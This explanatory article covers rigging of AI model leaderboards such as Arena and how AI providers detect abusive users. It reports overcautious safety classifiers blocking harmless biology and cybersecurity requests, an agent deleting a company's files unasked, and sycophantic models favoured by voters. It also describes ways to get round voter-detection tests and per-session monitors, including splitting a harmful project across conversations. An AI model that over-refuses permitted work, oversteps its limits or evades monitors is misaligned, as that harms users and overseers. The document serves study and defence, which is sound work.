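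They explain these weaknesses by comparing the Bradley-Terry model with the Borda count, a way of counting votes in elections. Each voter ranks all n candidates, giving n points to their first choice, n − 1 to their second, and so on down to 1 for their last. The winner is the candidate whom voters, on average, rank above the most rivals. If every pair of AI models is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks them in the same order as the Borda count. In both systems, a candidate's place depends on who else is competing.

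For example, suppose that 60 voters prefer model B to model A and 40 prefer A to B. B wins by 160 points to 140. Then A's maker enters C, a slightly worse copy of A. The 60 voters now rank the models B, A, C, and the 40 rank them A, C, B. A now wins with 40 × 3 + 60 × 2 = 240 points to B's 60 × 3 + 40 × 1 = 220, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B.

One remedy is the harmonic Borda count, which gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. In the example, A gets 40 × 1 + 60 × 1/2 = 70 points and B gets 60 × 1 + 40 × 1/3 = 73, so B wins again. Earlier research on elections in two Pacific states found that strategic nomination worked in Kiribati, which uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, but seemed much less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic one.

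Fleisig and colleagues built a similar rule into the Bradley-Terry model by giving more weight to wins by highly placed models. The best version reduced the largest rise due to strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. A simpler defence is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once.

One proposed defense against strategic prompting is to sort prompts into groups and give each group equal weight. This would limit the damage from a flood of Hungarian prompts, but it could make small groups a target. If Scots counted as much as English, a few dozen votes on prompts in Scots could move the whole ranking. A site would have to combine very small groups or limit their weight.

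The more votes a ranking has, the more votes an attacker needs to rig it, roughly in proportion. When Fleisig and colleagues varied the size of the dataset, an attacker needed about the same percentage of the votes to achieve the same rise. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so matching the 10% in their experiments would take over 500,000. Arena's rankings for code and search are easier to rig because they are closer in size to the dataset in the experiments.

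### How few votes can separate the top models

A handful of votes can decide first place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, looked for the votes that most influenced a ranking. Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In both votes, the version that moved up had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th.

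These were the two most damaging votes the researchers could find, so losing two random votes would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two versions were nearly tied. A ranking based on MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much harder to change. The researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, to change the leader.

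Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three votes or adding nine could also change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Making one model overtake another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes on average across the datasets they studied. People who choose a model from a ranking should therefore treat models with overlapping margins of error as tied.

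### What an attack costs

No site can make rigging impossible, because a rich enough attacker could hire real people to vote. It can make rigging more expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues calculate the cost of an attack as follows:

cost = (N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + preparation

N is the number of actions the attacker needs, and m is the number each account can carry out before the site blocks it or flags it as suspicious. Preparation means building the classifier that recognises the target, which the researchers priced at $440. Without defences, one account is enough and actions cost almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440.

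Suppose, using invented figures, that the site allows 100 actions per account, an account costs $1, and solving a CAPTCHA (a test meant to block bots) for each action costs $0.002. An attack with 206,000 interactions would then cost $2,912, made up of $2,060 for 2,060 accounts, $412 for CAPTCHAs and $440 in other costs. Allowing only 10 actions per account would raise the total to $21,452, but would also block some honest visitors who are very active.

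A daily limit on each account is much weaker than it looks, because an attacker can spread the actions over many days. If the limit is 10 actions a day, an attacker willing to spend 100 days gets 1,000 actions from each account. The attacker then needs only 206 accounts, and the cost falls to $206 + $412 + $440 = $1,058.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest that rejecting repeated prompts might be more effective than CAPTCHAs, because the attacker would have to prepare a classifier for every new prompt. Each classifier costs about $2.20, so 206,000 interactions would cost about $453,000. But if the site rejects only prompts that have already led to a vote, the attacker can reuse a prompt until the target model appears, and would need only 3,127 prompts, for about $6,900.

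Even that estimate may be too high. The classifier that Min and colleagues trained also worked on new prompts, so an attacker with one like it would not have to pay $2.20 for each prompt. In a small test with answers from Arena itself, it recognised between 22 and 30 of every 30 answers to new prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

Arena uses several of these defences. Its May 2025 policy, published when the site was called LMArena, lists bot protection, CAPTCHAs, daily vote limits for each IP address and a delay before publishing results, which gives staff time to look for problems (LMArena, 2025). LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) describes stricter filters from that July. The site keeps only a limited number of votes for the most common 0.5% of prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to find out which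 model is answering, which affects less than 4%.

### Finding dishonest voters

A site can also look for voters whose choices differ from everyone else's. Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which starts by multiplying together the chances that an honest voter would have made each of the choices:

L = chance of vote 1 × chance of vote 2 × … × chance of vote n

T = −2 × ln(L)

T rises as a voter's votes become less likely. The site simulates many honest voters and calculates the share whose T is at least as high as the real voter's. It flags the voter if that share is below 1%.

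If a site applies this test to each contest separately, it can miss obvious favouritism. A model that leads all its opponents by 50 points should win 57% of its contests. A typical honest voter who sees that model 20 times would have a T of about 27.3. Someone who votes against it every time has a T of 33.9, and the test flags them. But someone who votes for it every time has a T of only 22.4. They look more normal than an honest voter because each of their votes was the more likely choice, even though hardly any honest voter would vote for the model all 20 times.

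Counting the model's wins would catch this voter. An honest voter's chance of picking the model in all 20 of 20 contests is 0.5715²⁰, or about 1 in 72,000. But a perfect record doesn't prove cheating if the site checks 100,000 voters who have each seen the model 20 times. Even if all of them were honest, an average of 1.4 would have a perfect record by luck, and there would be a 75% chance of at least one. If the site flagged everyone whose votes had less than a 1% chance of occurring under honest voting, it could flag up to 1,000 honest people.

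A longer run is stronger evidence of rigging. The chance of 25 wins in 25 contests is about 1 in 1.2 million, so the site would expect 0.08 such records among 100,000 honest voters. Checking each voter for favouritism towards hundreds of different models would produce more coincidences, so the site would have to demand stronger evidence.

An honest voter can also have a perfect record. The calculation assumes that every voter has the same 57% chance of preferring the model. If the model wins 90% of its contests in Hungarian, an honest voter who writes in Hungarian has a 12% chance of choosing it 20 times out of 20. A site should therefore set suspicious votes aside and look for other evidence before it punishes anyone.

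The opposite problem is that many attackers would never build up a long record. If Arena picked evenly from 300 models, a voter would need about 3,000 contests to see a particular model 20 times. An attacker could cast only a few votes from each of many accounts, and Arena would notice nothing odd unless it could link the accounts.

An attacker can also hide among honest voters. In simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the likelihood test caught attackers who voted at random in contests without the target, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking. Min and colleagues found that one attacker could cut the detection rate to 20% by voting normally about a fifth of the time, which reduced the target's rise by less than 15%.

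Publishing slightly false scores could expose attackers who copy the ranking. Huang, Nasr and colleagues add random noise to each score before release, while the site keeps the true scores. The site then calculates a likelihood ratio:

ratio = chance of these votes under the published scores / chance under the true scores

For example, suppose a model's true lead over its opponents is 50 points, but the published scores put it 30 points behind. An honest voter should choose it in about 57% of contests, and an attacker who follows the published scores in about 46%. If a voter chooses it in 46 of 100 contests, the ratio is about 12, meaning that this result is about 12 times as likely from an attacker following the false scores as from an honest voter. One such result is weak evidence, but a site could combine results from many models.

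More noise catches more attackers but makes the published ranking less accurate. Adding noise is also hard to reconcile with publishing the votes, because anyone who has them could calculate the true scores. In its 2025 policy, LMArena promised to release all the votes behind its public ranking so that others could reproduce it.

Min and colleagues tested a cruder filter, which removes individual votes that contradict the expected result. Even when it discarded every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their most effective attacks raised a model six or seven places. The filter would also distort an honest ranking, because it would erase every loss by a model with a 75% chance of beating its opponent and make that model appear unbeatable.

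Since September 2025, Arena has removed the votes of users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It said these votes were arbitrary and did not reflect the quality of the answers. A filter like this should catch careless voters, who are probably more common than attackers and also make the ranking less accurate.

### Private tests by AI companies

Companies that make the models can gain an advantage without rigging votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. A company can compare how such versions score and publish only the best one. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena, so they had a stake in the outcome as well as first-hand experience.

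Choosing the highest of several scores rewards luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test in which the same model was entered twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

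The two sides disagree more sharply about the size of the benefit. In the researchers' simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates that choosing the best of 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

Much of the disagreement is about how much the versions differ. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. The best of 50 draws averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of only about 5. Voting noise alone would produce a spread of about 5 points after 3,000 votes, but a spread of 27 points would require real differences between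 the versions.

When the researchers entered two versions of another Cohere model, both strong candidates for release, one scored 1,097 and the other 1,059. With margins of error of around 20 to 30 points, the 38-point gap suggests a real difference between the versions but does not establish one.

New votes remove only the part of a version's advantage that came from luck. LMArena considers it good that the real advantage remains, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best models. But the version that wins on Arena may just suit the people who vote there, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that those voters often preferred answers that didn't push back. A company that chose among 27 versions by their Arena scores could release one of the more sycophantic ones.

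A company could also enter a version of its model that most customers never get. Meta did something like this with Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was customised to appeal to human voters, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI. Arena added the public version to its ranking and changed its rules.

Companies can also learn from the data the contests produce. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, partly because the site showed their models more often. On some days, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena replied that it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

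The researchers trained a model on different mixtures of examples to see whether Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. That objection was reasonable at the time, but Arena's success in 2026 with image generators trained on its visitors' votes makes the researchers' concern more credible.

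The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address some of these problems:

- If Arena tested a model before its release, the score stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.
- A company that wants a score on the ranking before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical.
- If the public version turns out to be different, Arena removes the model until it can test it again.
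- Arena publishes a list of the models it has retired from contests.

Arena still lets companies test several versions of a model in private, as far as its capacity allows, and gives them the results privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and setting a strict limit, such as three versions at a time. Without those changes, readers cannot tell whether a model was the only version its maker tested or the best of 30.

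Since June 2026, Arena has ranked agents partly by how users behave, rather than by votes alone. It considers, for example, whether users download the files an agent produces, express disapproval or ask it to try again. An attacker could fake some of these signals, but that would probably take longer than clicking a vote button.

The measures can reward the wrong behavior. Arena's steerability measure originally recorded whether an agent fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. An agent that made more mistakes therefore had more chances to score, and one that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the calculation to also reward agents for not needing correction.

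## Detecting abusive users

Providers of AI assistants also have to find users who write malware, run scams or steal access. A single message is enough to identify some of these users. Others never write anything suspicious, and providers can detect them only from their payments, working hours or the number of accounts sending the same request.

### Kinds of abuse and their traces

| Kind of abuse | Where the traces usually are | Who can look similar |
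| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests, such as for malware or weapons | The words of the request and the answer | Security staff, students, novelists |
| Fraud and influence campaigns | Topics, languages and working hours across accounts, and posts on other websites | Marketing agencies, translators |
| Automated extraction of a model's abilities | Volume, repetition and timing across accounts | Businesses that process documents in bulk |
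| Breaches of access rules, such as reselling access | Payments, connections and sign-up details | Travellers, people who use VPNs for privacy |
| Cruelty towards the model | Insults, threats and bullying commands | People who quote abuse or swear at a bug |

The wording of a harmful request is evidence of abuse, but it may not be enough to identify an abusive user. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It prohibits some uses, such as ransomware, and considers others benign, such as fixing bugs. The other two groups are high-risk and low-risk "dual use" requests, which both attackers and defenders make. A company may hire somebody to break into its network and report the weaknesses, and that person needs the same help as a criminal. The two differ in who they are and whether the network's owner agreed, and a criminal can lie about both.

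Fraudsters and propagandists mostly need help with ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, whose staff used ChatGPT to write advertisements, update a website and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. Many legitimate businesses make such requests, but the scammers also asked for daily reports that gave each customer a "kill" value, their estimate of how much they could take from the victim at the end.

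Automated extraction means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are a sign of extraction. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest campaign the company has measured, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. That is roughly 850 requests a day per account, far more than most people could type, but a business that uses Claude to process invoices could send that many.

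People who break access rules may have innocent conversations. For example, someone in a country Anthropic does not serve might use a reseller's account to get help with algebra. Anthropic therefore looks for irregular patterns in metadata (information about requests rather than their content) and can require the owner of a suspicious account to prove their identity.

Cruelty towards a model is hard to detect, and whether it should count as abuse is debatable. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation tool on conversations from an arena-style website. The word list flagged 2.12% of users' messages and the moderation tool flagged 3.65%. At least one flagged 4.96%, and both flagged only about 0.8%. The word list caught bullying commands that contained nothing offensive. The moderation tool often caught requests for racist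 jokes, which are unpleasant but not aimed at the assistant. Of 223 messages that only the moderation tool had flagged, about 8% were directed at the assistant.

### Classifiers on messages and answers

Detection usually starts with an abuse classifier that checks the user's message, the model's answer or both. Checking the message can stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. Checking the answer helps when the request is vague or disguised, because a useful answer still has to contain the dangerous information.

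Known images of child abuse are simpler to detect because matching them doesn't require guessing what the user meant. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes comparing hashes, or digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with databases of known material.

Text takes more judgement, and reading all of it with a large model is expensive. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens. One solution is to run a cheap check first and a more expensive one only on the text it selects. NeuralTrust, a security company, describes such a system for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A fast classifier picks out content about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower model then reasons about whether the answer breaks the rules. For two versions of GPT-5.6, another classifier monitors the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. If the classifier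 detects signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer for a separate check.

Reading activations takes little extra computation because the assistant has already computed them. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a large model's activations at every token. Its training used more than a million labelled pieces of agents' work from automated attacks and outside suppliers. In a test, the classifier caught 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. With 64 people using the system at once, the classifier reduced the amount of text the model could produce by only 0.6%, though it needed an extra graphics processor.

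Every classifier also needs a threshold, and a strict one blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a cybersecurity request had to look clearly safe for Fable 5 to answer it. A large margin makes sense when the classifier only hands the request to another model. But if a flag counted as evidence against the user's account, a margin large enough to catch nearly every attacker would also put many students under suspicion.

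### Why most flags can be wrong

A classifier with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because abuse is rare. In an invented example, a provider has 1 million accounts, of which 0.1% are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of abusive accounts and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 abusive accounts and 9,990 innocent ones, so its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are abusive) is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%.

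The provider could then have another system review the flagged accounts. If this review catches 90% of the remaining abusers and wrongly flags 2% of the remaining innocent users, the result looks much better:

| Stage | Abusers | Innocent users | Share who are abusers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Flagged again by the review | 810 | 200 | 80% |

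The review raises precision tenfold but misses another 90 abusers. This calculation assumes that the review's errors are independent of the classifier's. However, many of the 9,990 innocent users the classifier flags are toxicologists, crime writers and security researchers, whose conversations could easily mislead the review as well.

Suppose the review wrongly flags 30% of this group instead of 2%. It would flag 2,997 innocent users along with the 810 abusers, and precision would be 21%. A company that tested the review on ordinary users might still find a 2% false-positive rate and so expect a precision of 80%.

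Errors overlap most when two checks analyse the same text or were trained on the same labelled examples. They can also overlap when the checks use different versions of one language model. A check of payment records, or of whether a security researcher has permission, would probably make different mistakes from a check of the conversation. A company can estimate the overlap by having people review a random sample of the accounts that both checks flagged.

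The base rate can be even lower than in this example, particularly for single answers. In its report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, before counting other safeguards, so about one answer in 2,150 would break the policy. A classifier that caught 90% of these answers and had a false-positive rate of 1% would have a precision of about 4%.

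### Reviewing whole conversations

A user's intent is often unclear from a single message. A question about how long a sedative stays in the blood could come from a nurse, a worried patient or somebody planning to drug a date. The rest of the conversation may suggest abuse, for example if the user has already asked how to give someone the drug without their knowledge. It may also suggest an innocent reason, for example if the earlier messages were about tomorrow's surgery.

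A user can split a harmful project across separate conversations. *Magnet* (2026) found that this method worked across several subjects and model families. Checking each session on its own failed because no session contained the whole goal. *Magnet* recommends that providers track what a user has obtained from the system over time and treat this separately from the user's intent. A provider would then notice that an account had gradually collected most of the pieces of a dangerous tool, even if every request came with a plausible excuse.

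Other attacks become visible only when a provider compares many requests. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will get past the safeguards. On its own, any one of them could be an ordinary request that the model refused. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic therefore began to require that business customers' conversations with its most capable models be stored for 30 days.

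A provider that stores everything still needs a person or system to read it. Anthropic's method of summarising summaries, which it also uses to look for possible cyberattacks, makes this manageable, but a summary may leave out the detail that matters. *Magnet* found that simple ways of compressing a user's history could lose the relevant signal when the user added irrelevant material. A provider that relies on summaries should test whether they keep that signal despite such padding, and let investigators read the original text when it is available.

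### Combining evidence into a risk score

Weak signals can add up to strong evidence. One way to combine them is to start with the odds that an account is abusive and update these odds with each new signal:

new odds = old odds × (share of abusers who show the signal / share of innocent users who show it)

Suppose 0.1% of users are abusive, and abusers are three times as likely as innocent users to show each of several signals, such as hiding their location, sharing a payment card with other accounts or asking about malware. One such signal raises the probability of abuse from 0.1% to 0.3%. Five raise it to 20%, and seven to 69%. A provider would be wrong to act on any one signal alone, but seven together could justify an investigation.

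This calculation also requires the signals to be independent among abusers and among innocent users. If a pharmacist asks about poisons on seven different days, all seven signals come from the same job and should count for little more than one. Multiplying them as if they were independent would make the pharmacist look more dangerous with each question. A score should therefore combine different kinds of evidence and give evidence less weight as it ages. It should also fall when there is evidence in the user's favour, such as proof that they work in a pharmacy.

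Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, give an unusually detailed account of a score that Anthropic uses. They applied it to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. It runs from 0 to 100 and has three parts:

- up to 35 points for the threat, including how clear the user's intent is, how skilled they are and how they try to avoid detection
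- up to 35 points for how much the model can help with the requested harm, with more points for tools that can act automatically
- up to 30 points for the actual or potential damage

Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, which accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The number of different attack techniques was not a much better guide. The highest-scoring attacker, a suspected state-sponsored group with the full 100 points, used 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more. Using Claude to move from one hacked computer to others in the same network was a better sign of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for all accounts.

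All 832 accounts had already been banned, so the study does not show how well the score separates abusers from innocent users. The score measures how dangerous a known attacker is, whereas the risk scores in the example above estimate how likely an account is to be abusive. A provider needs both to decide what to investigate first. An account with a 5% chance of planning a catastrophic attack may deserve attention before one with a 60% chance of sending spam.

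### How investigators find cases

Human investigators can follow up evidence that is not in a classifier's input, but they have little time. If each investigation took 20 minutes (an invented figure), investigating the 10,890 accounts that the classifier flagged in the earlier example would take 3,630 hours. Investigating only the 1,010 accounts that remained after the review in that example would take about 337 hours.

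Not all cases begin with a flag. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators get leads from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources. They also look for sudden spikes in an account's activity and monitor hacker forums. One investigation in OpenAI's February 2026 report started with a lead from Meta. A ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, was writing articles about African politics. Many of them appeared under the name of a supposed academic with a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but OpenAI found no credible evidence that this person existed. The author's photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

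Another case in the report shows how investigators combine weak signals. Several accounts drafted emails inviting American officials and policy analysts to do paid consulting for a company in Hong Kong. Some of the requests looked like ordinary recruitment, but the users wrote in the simplified Chinese characters common on the mainland, worked mostly during mainland office hours and used VPNs. They also asked for emails that flattered the recipients, created urgency and quickly moved them to a video call. Many honest recruiters do one or two of these things. OpenAI concluded only that the pattern suggested a possible attempt by a hostile power to recruit the recipients.

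Some users make investigators' work easier by disclosing what they do. OpenAI found workers at Cambodian scam centres who asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer".

The content that best reveals abuse may not be the kind a classifier is trained to detect. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content. A classifier trained to recognise propaganda might have flagged little in these accounts, although their reports described the operation in detail.

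These reports cover only the abusers whom companies caught. They are useful for learning which signs of abuse to look for, but not for estimating what share of campaigns went undetected. They also rely heavily on what abusers wrote about themselves, and a scammer reporting to a boss has reasons to exaggerate.

### Performance in tests and on live traffic

A test set contains examples already labelled as harmful or harmless, so researchers can calculate a classifier's recall (the share of harmful examples it catches) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless examples it flags). The 93.1% that Alfano and colleagues report is recall on a test set, with the classifier set to flag no more than 5% of harmless runs in a separate set of examples. In a system where harmful runs are rare, that limit would allow far more false alarms than correct flags. If 0.1% of a million runs were harmful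 (an invented figure) and the classifier caught every one, it could still flag about 50,000 harmless runs. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, would then be about 2%.

Other tests measure whether the model refuses. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. When one of Anthropic's outside partners tested Fable 5, the model complied with none of the harmful cybersecurity requests, even when the testers used 30 publicly known ways of getting round safeguards. Each request was a single message, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would respond to a project spread over a month.

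On live traffic, companies more often report how frequently their safeguards trigger. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes some dangerous sessions and others involving research that Anthropic had chosen to restrict, so it is not a false-positive rate. But unless nearly one user in twenty was attempting misuse, the classifiers probably interrupted many more innocent people than attackers.

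Biology was the extreme case. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which is why a question about protein could set off the safeguards. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's testing, the new version handed biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic also checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and risky research. Anthropic reports that the later Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5, a less capable model.

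Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because nobody knows how much abuse the classifier missed. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 100 abusers among 989,110 unflagged accounts. A reviewer would have to examine about 9,900 randomly chosen unflagged accounts to expect to find one abuser. A company can save effort by sampling more heavily from accounts with middling scores and then correcting its estimate for the uneven sampling. It can also have employees pose as abusers and see how many the system catches, although employees may not think of everything a determined criminal would.

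Outsiders have even less evidence. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested commercial detection products but had no access to the monitors that Anthropic and other leading companies use themselves, and found no public evaluation of them. The companies have since published more figures, but mostly on different tests or with different definitions of harm, so nobody can use them to tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic is better at finding abusers.

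### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Looking for abuse across many conversations is bad for privacy if employees have to read them all. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a partial solution called Clio. A Claude model summarises each conversation without private details, and the system groups similar summaries. It then gives each group a title and description, and leaves out groups that are too small. An analyst might learn that several thousand people had asked for help with cover letters, without seeing any of the letters.

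Anthropic also used Clio to detect abuse from the start. It found a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although their individual conversations looked unremarkable. Anthropic now describes the tool under its full name, Claude insights and observations, as a way to measure how people use Claude and to inform its safeguards, for example through research on the emotional effects of using Claude.

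Grouping conversations finds common problems better than rare ones. A lone attacker may not resemble enough other users to form a group, and leaving out small groups to protect privacy can hide the people investigators most want to find. By contrast, the summaries Anthropic uses to review agents stay linked to an account, so investigators can act on them, but they also reveal more about the account's owner.

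Businesses with confidential data have objected to letting a provider store their conversations at all. In August 2026 OpenAI began testing a system for them, Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic's answer, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can keep the conversations in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems analyse recent activity and send any flags to the customer's staff for review, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The system entered public testing in November 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's access key,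 since the bank also wants to catch the thief. It would be less useful if the customer's own managers were behind the abuse.

### What changes with agents

Agents produce far more activity than chat assistants, much of it while nobody is watching. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions overnight and a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A provider that treated every flag as evidence of abuse would suspect most users who left such an agent running overnight. It makes more sense to judge the actions together, along with the task the user gave the agent.

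Legitimate automation can look much like an attack. A backup program copies many files, as a data thief does, and a company's security team may scan its own network every night. Timing is also less informative than it used to be, because an account that is active for 20 hours without a break may belong to a developer with a coding agent.

Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the attackers they studied had misused Claude Code, but attackers who used other versions of Claude were about equally dangerous. They think the way attackers organise the agent's work is a better sign of how dangerous they are. The group with the maximum score had built a system in which Claude Code ran hacking tools, chose what to examine next and moved through a victim's network with little human direction. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of autonomous activity. But honest users also want agents to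 run tools and choose the next step without asking, so autonomy can only be one signal among several.

Permission would be a more useful signal, but an agent cannot easily tell whether a user has it. Anthropic gives security professionals who pass its Cyber Verification Program access to models with less restrictive classifiers. This should reduce false positives among the people who suffer most from them. But verification doesn't establish that a professional has permission for a particular job, and it makes their account more valuable to thieves.

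An agent can also do damage that its user never asked for, and Anthropic reports having seen this happen. If an agent deletes a company's files while trying to free up disk space, the log may look like a record of sabotage. An investigator has to compare the user's instructions with the agent's actions before holding the user responsible.

### Several people behind one account

An account's risk score can be misleading when several people use the account. Requests from a thief with a stolen access key arrive mixed in with the owner's. Each one may look ordinary on its own, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, a criminal used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A sudden change in an account's subjects, tools or location may be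 the best clue to theft, and investigators who see one should consider that possibility before they blame the owner.

Some people do not know which provider they are using. Anthropic says that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If Moonshot spread them evenly, each account sent about six requests a day, fewer than many genuine users send. The requests would have looked genuine because real people had written them. A provider has to link the accounts to find such a network.

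The most common kind of shared account is legitimate. A company that builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's models may send the questions of 50,000 students through one account. OpenAI asks developers to attach a code, called a safety identifier, to each user, which lets it distinguish a student asking about nerve gas from the thousands doing homework.

A code should not reveal who the user is. OpenAI suggests creating it by hashing an email address or internal user ID, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters. OpenAI can then connect a student's requests over time without receiving their email address. If it is highly confident that a student has broken the rules, it blocks that student's code.

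When a business's requests as a whole repeatedly reach a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns errors and sends the business a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the business's access to GPT-5. Businesses nevertheless don't have to send OpenAI identifiers for their users.

These identifiers also depend on the developer using them properly. They do not carry over automatically between OpenAI's services, so a developer who offers both text and images has to send the same code to each. If an app generates a new code for every session, OpenAI cannot add up weak signals from one user over several days. If it uses one code for a whole school, a single student can get everyone there blocked, and OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. Even a correct code identifies an account rather than a person, so a blocked student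 who signs up again with another email address will get a new code and a clean record unless the developer prevents it.

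## Linking accounts run by the same person or group

An abuser can escape a bad risk score by opening another account. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scam centres that start again after a ban and change some of their behaviour. The person who carried out the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, had a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned the first. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

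An abuser can also spread their activity over many accounts from the start. Suppose a provider investigates any account that sends more than 50 suspicious requests a week. Someone could send 600 a week without being investigated by sending 20 from each of 30 accounts.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested monitors on real chat logs by planting 50 accounts that worked together, each sending about as many questions as an ordinary user. Monitors that checked each account separately detected almost none of these campaigns. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with unusually similar questions detected a campaign about maths in 93% of weeks.

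### From shared signals to clusters

Several kinds of evidence can suggest that two accounts have the same operator, though each has innocent explanations:

- a payment card, which relatives or colleagues may share
- a device, such as a family tablet
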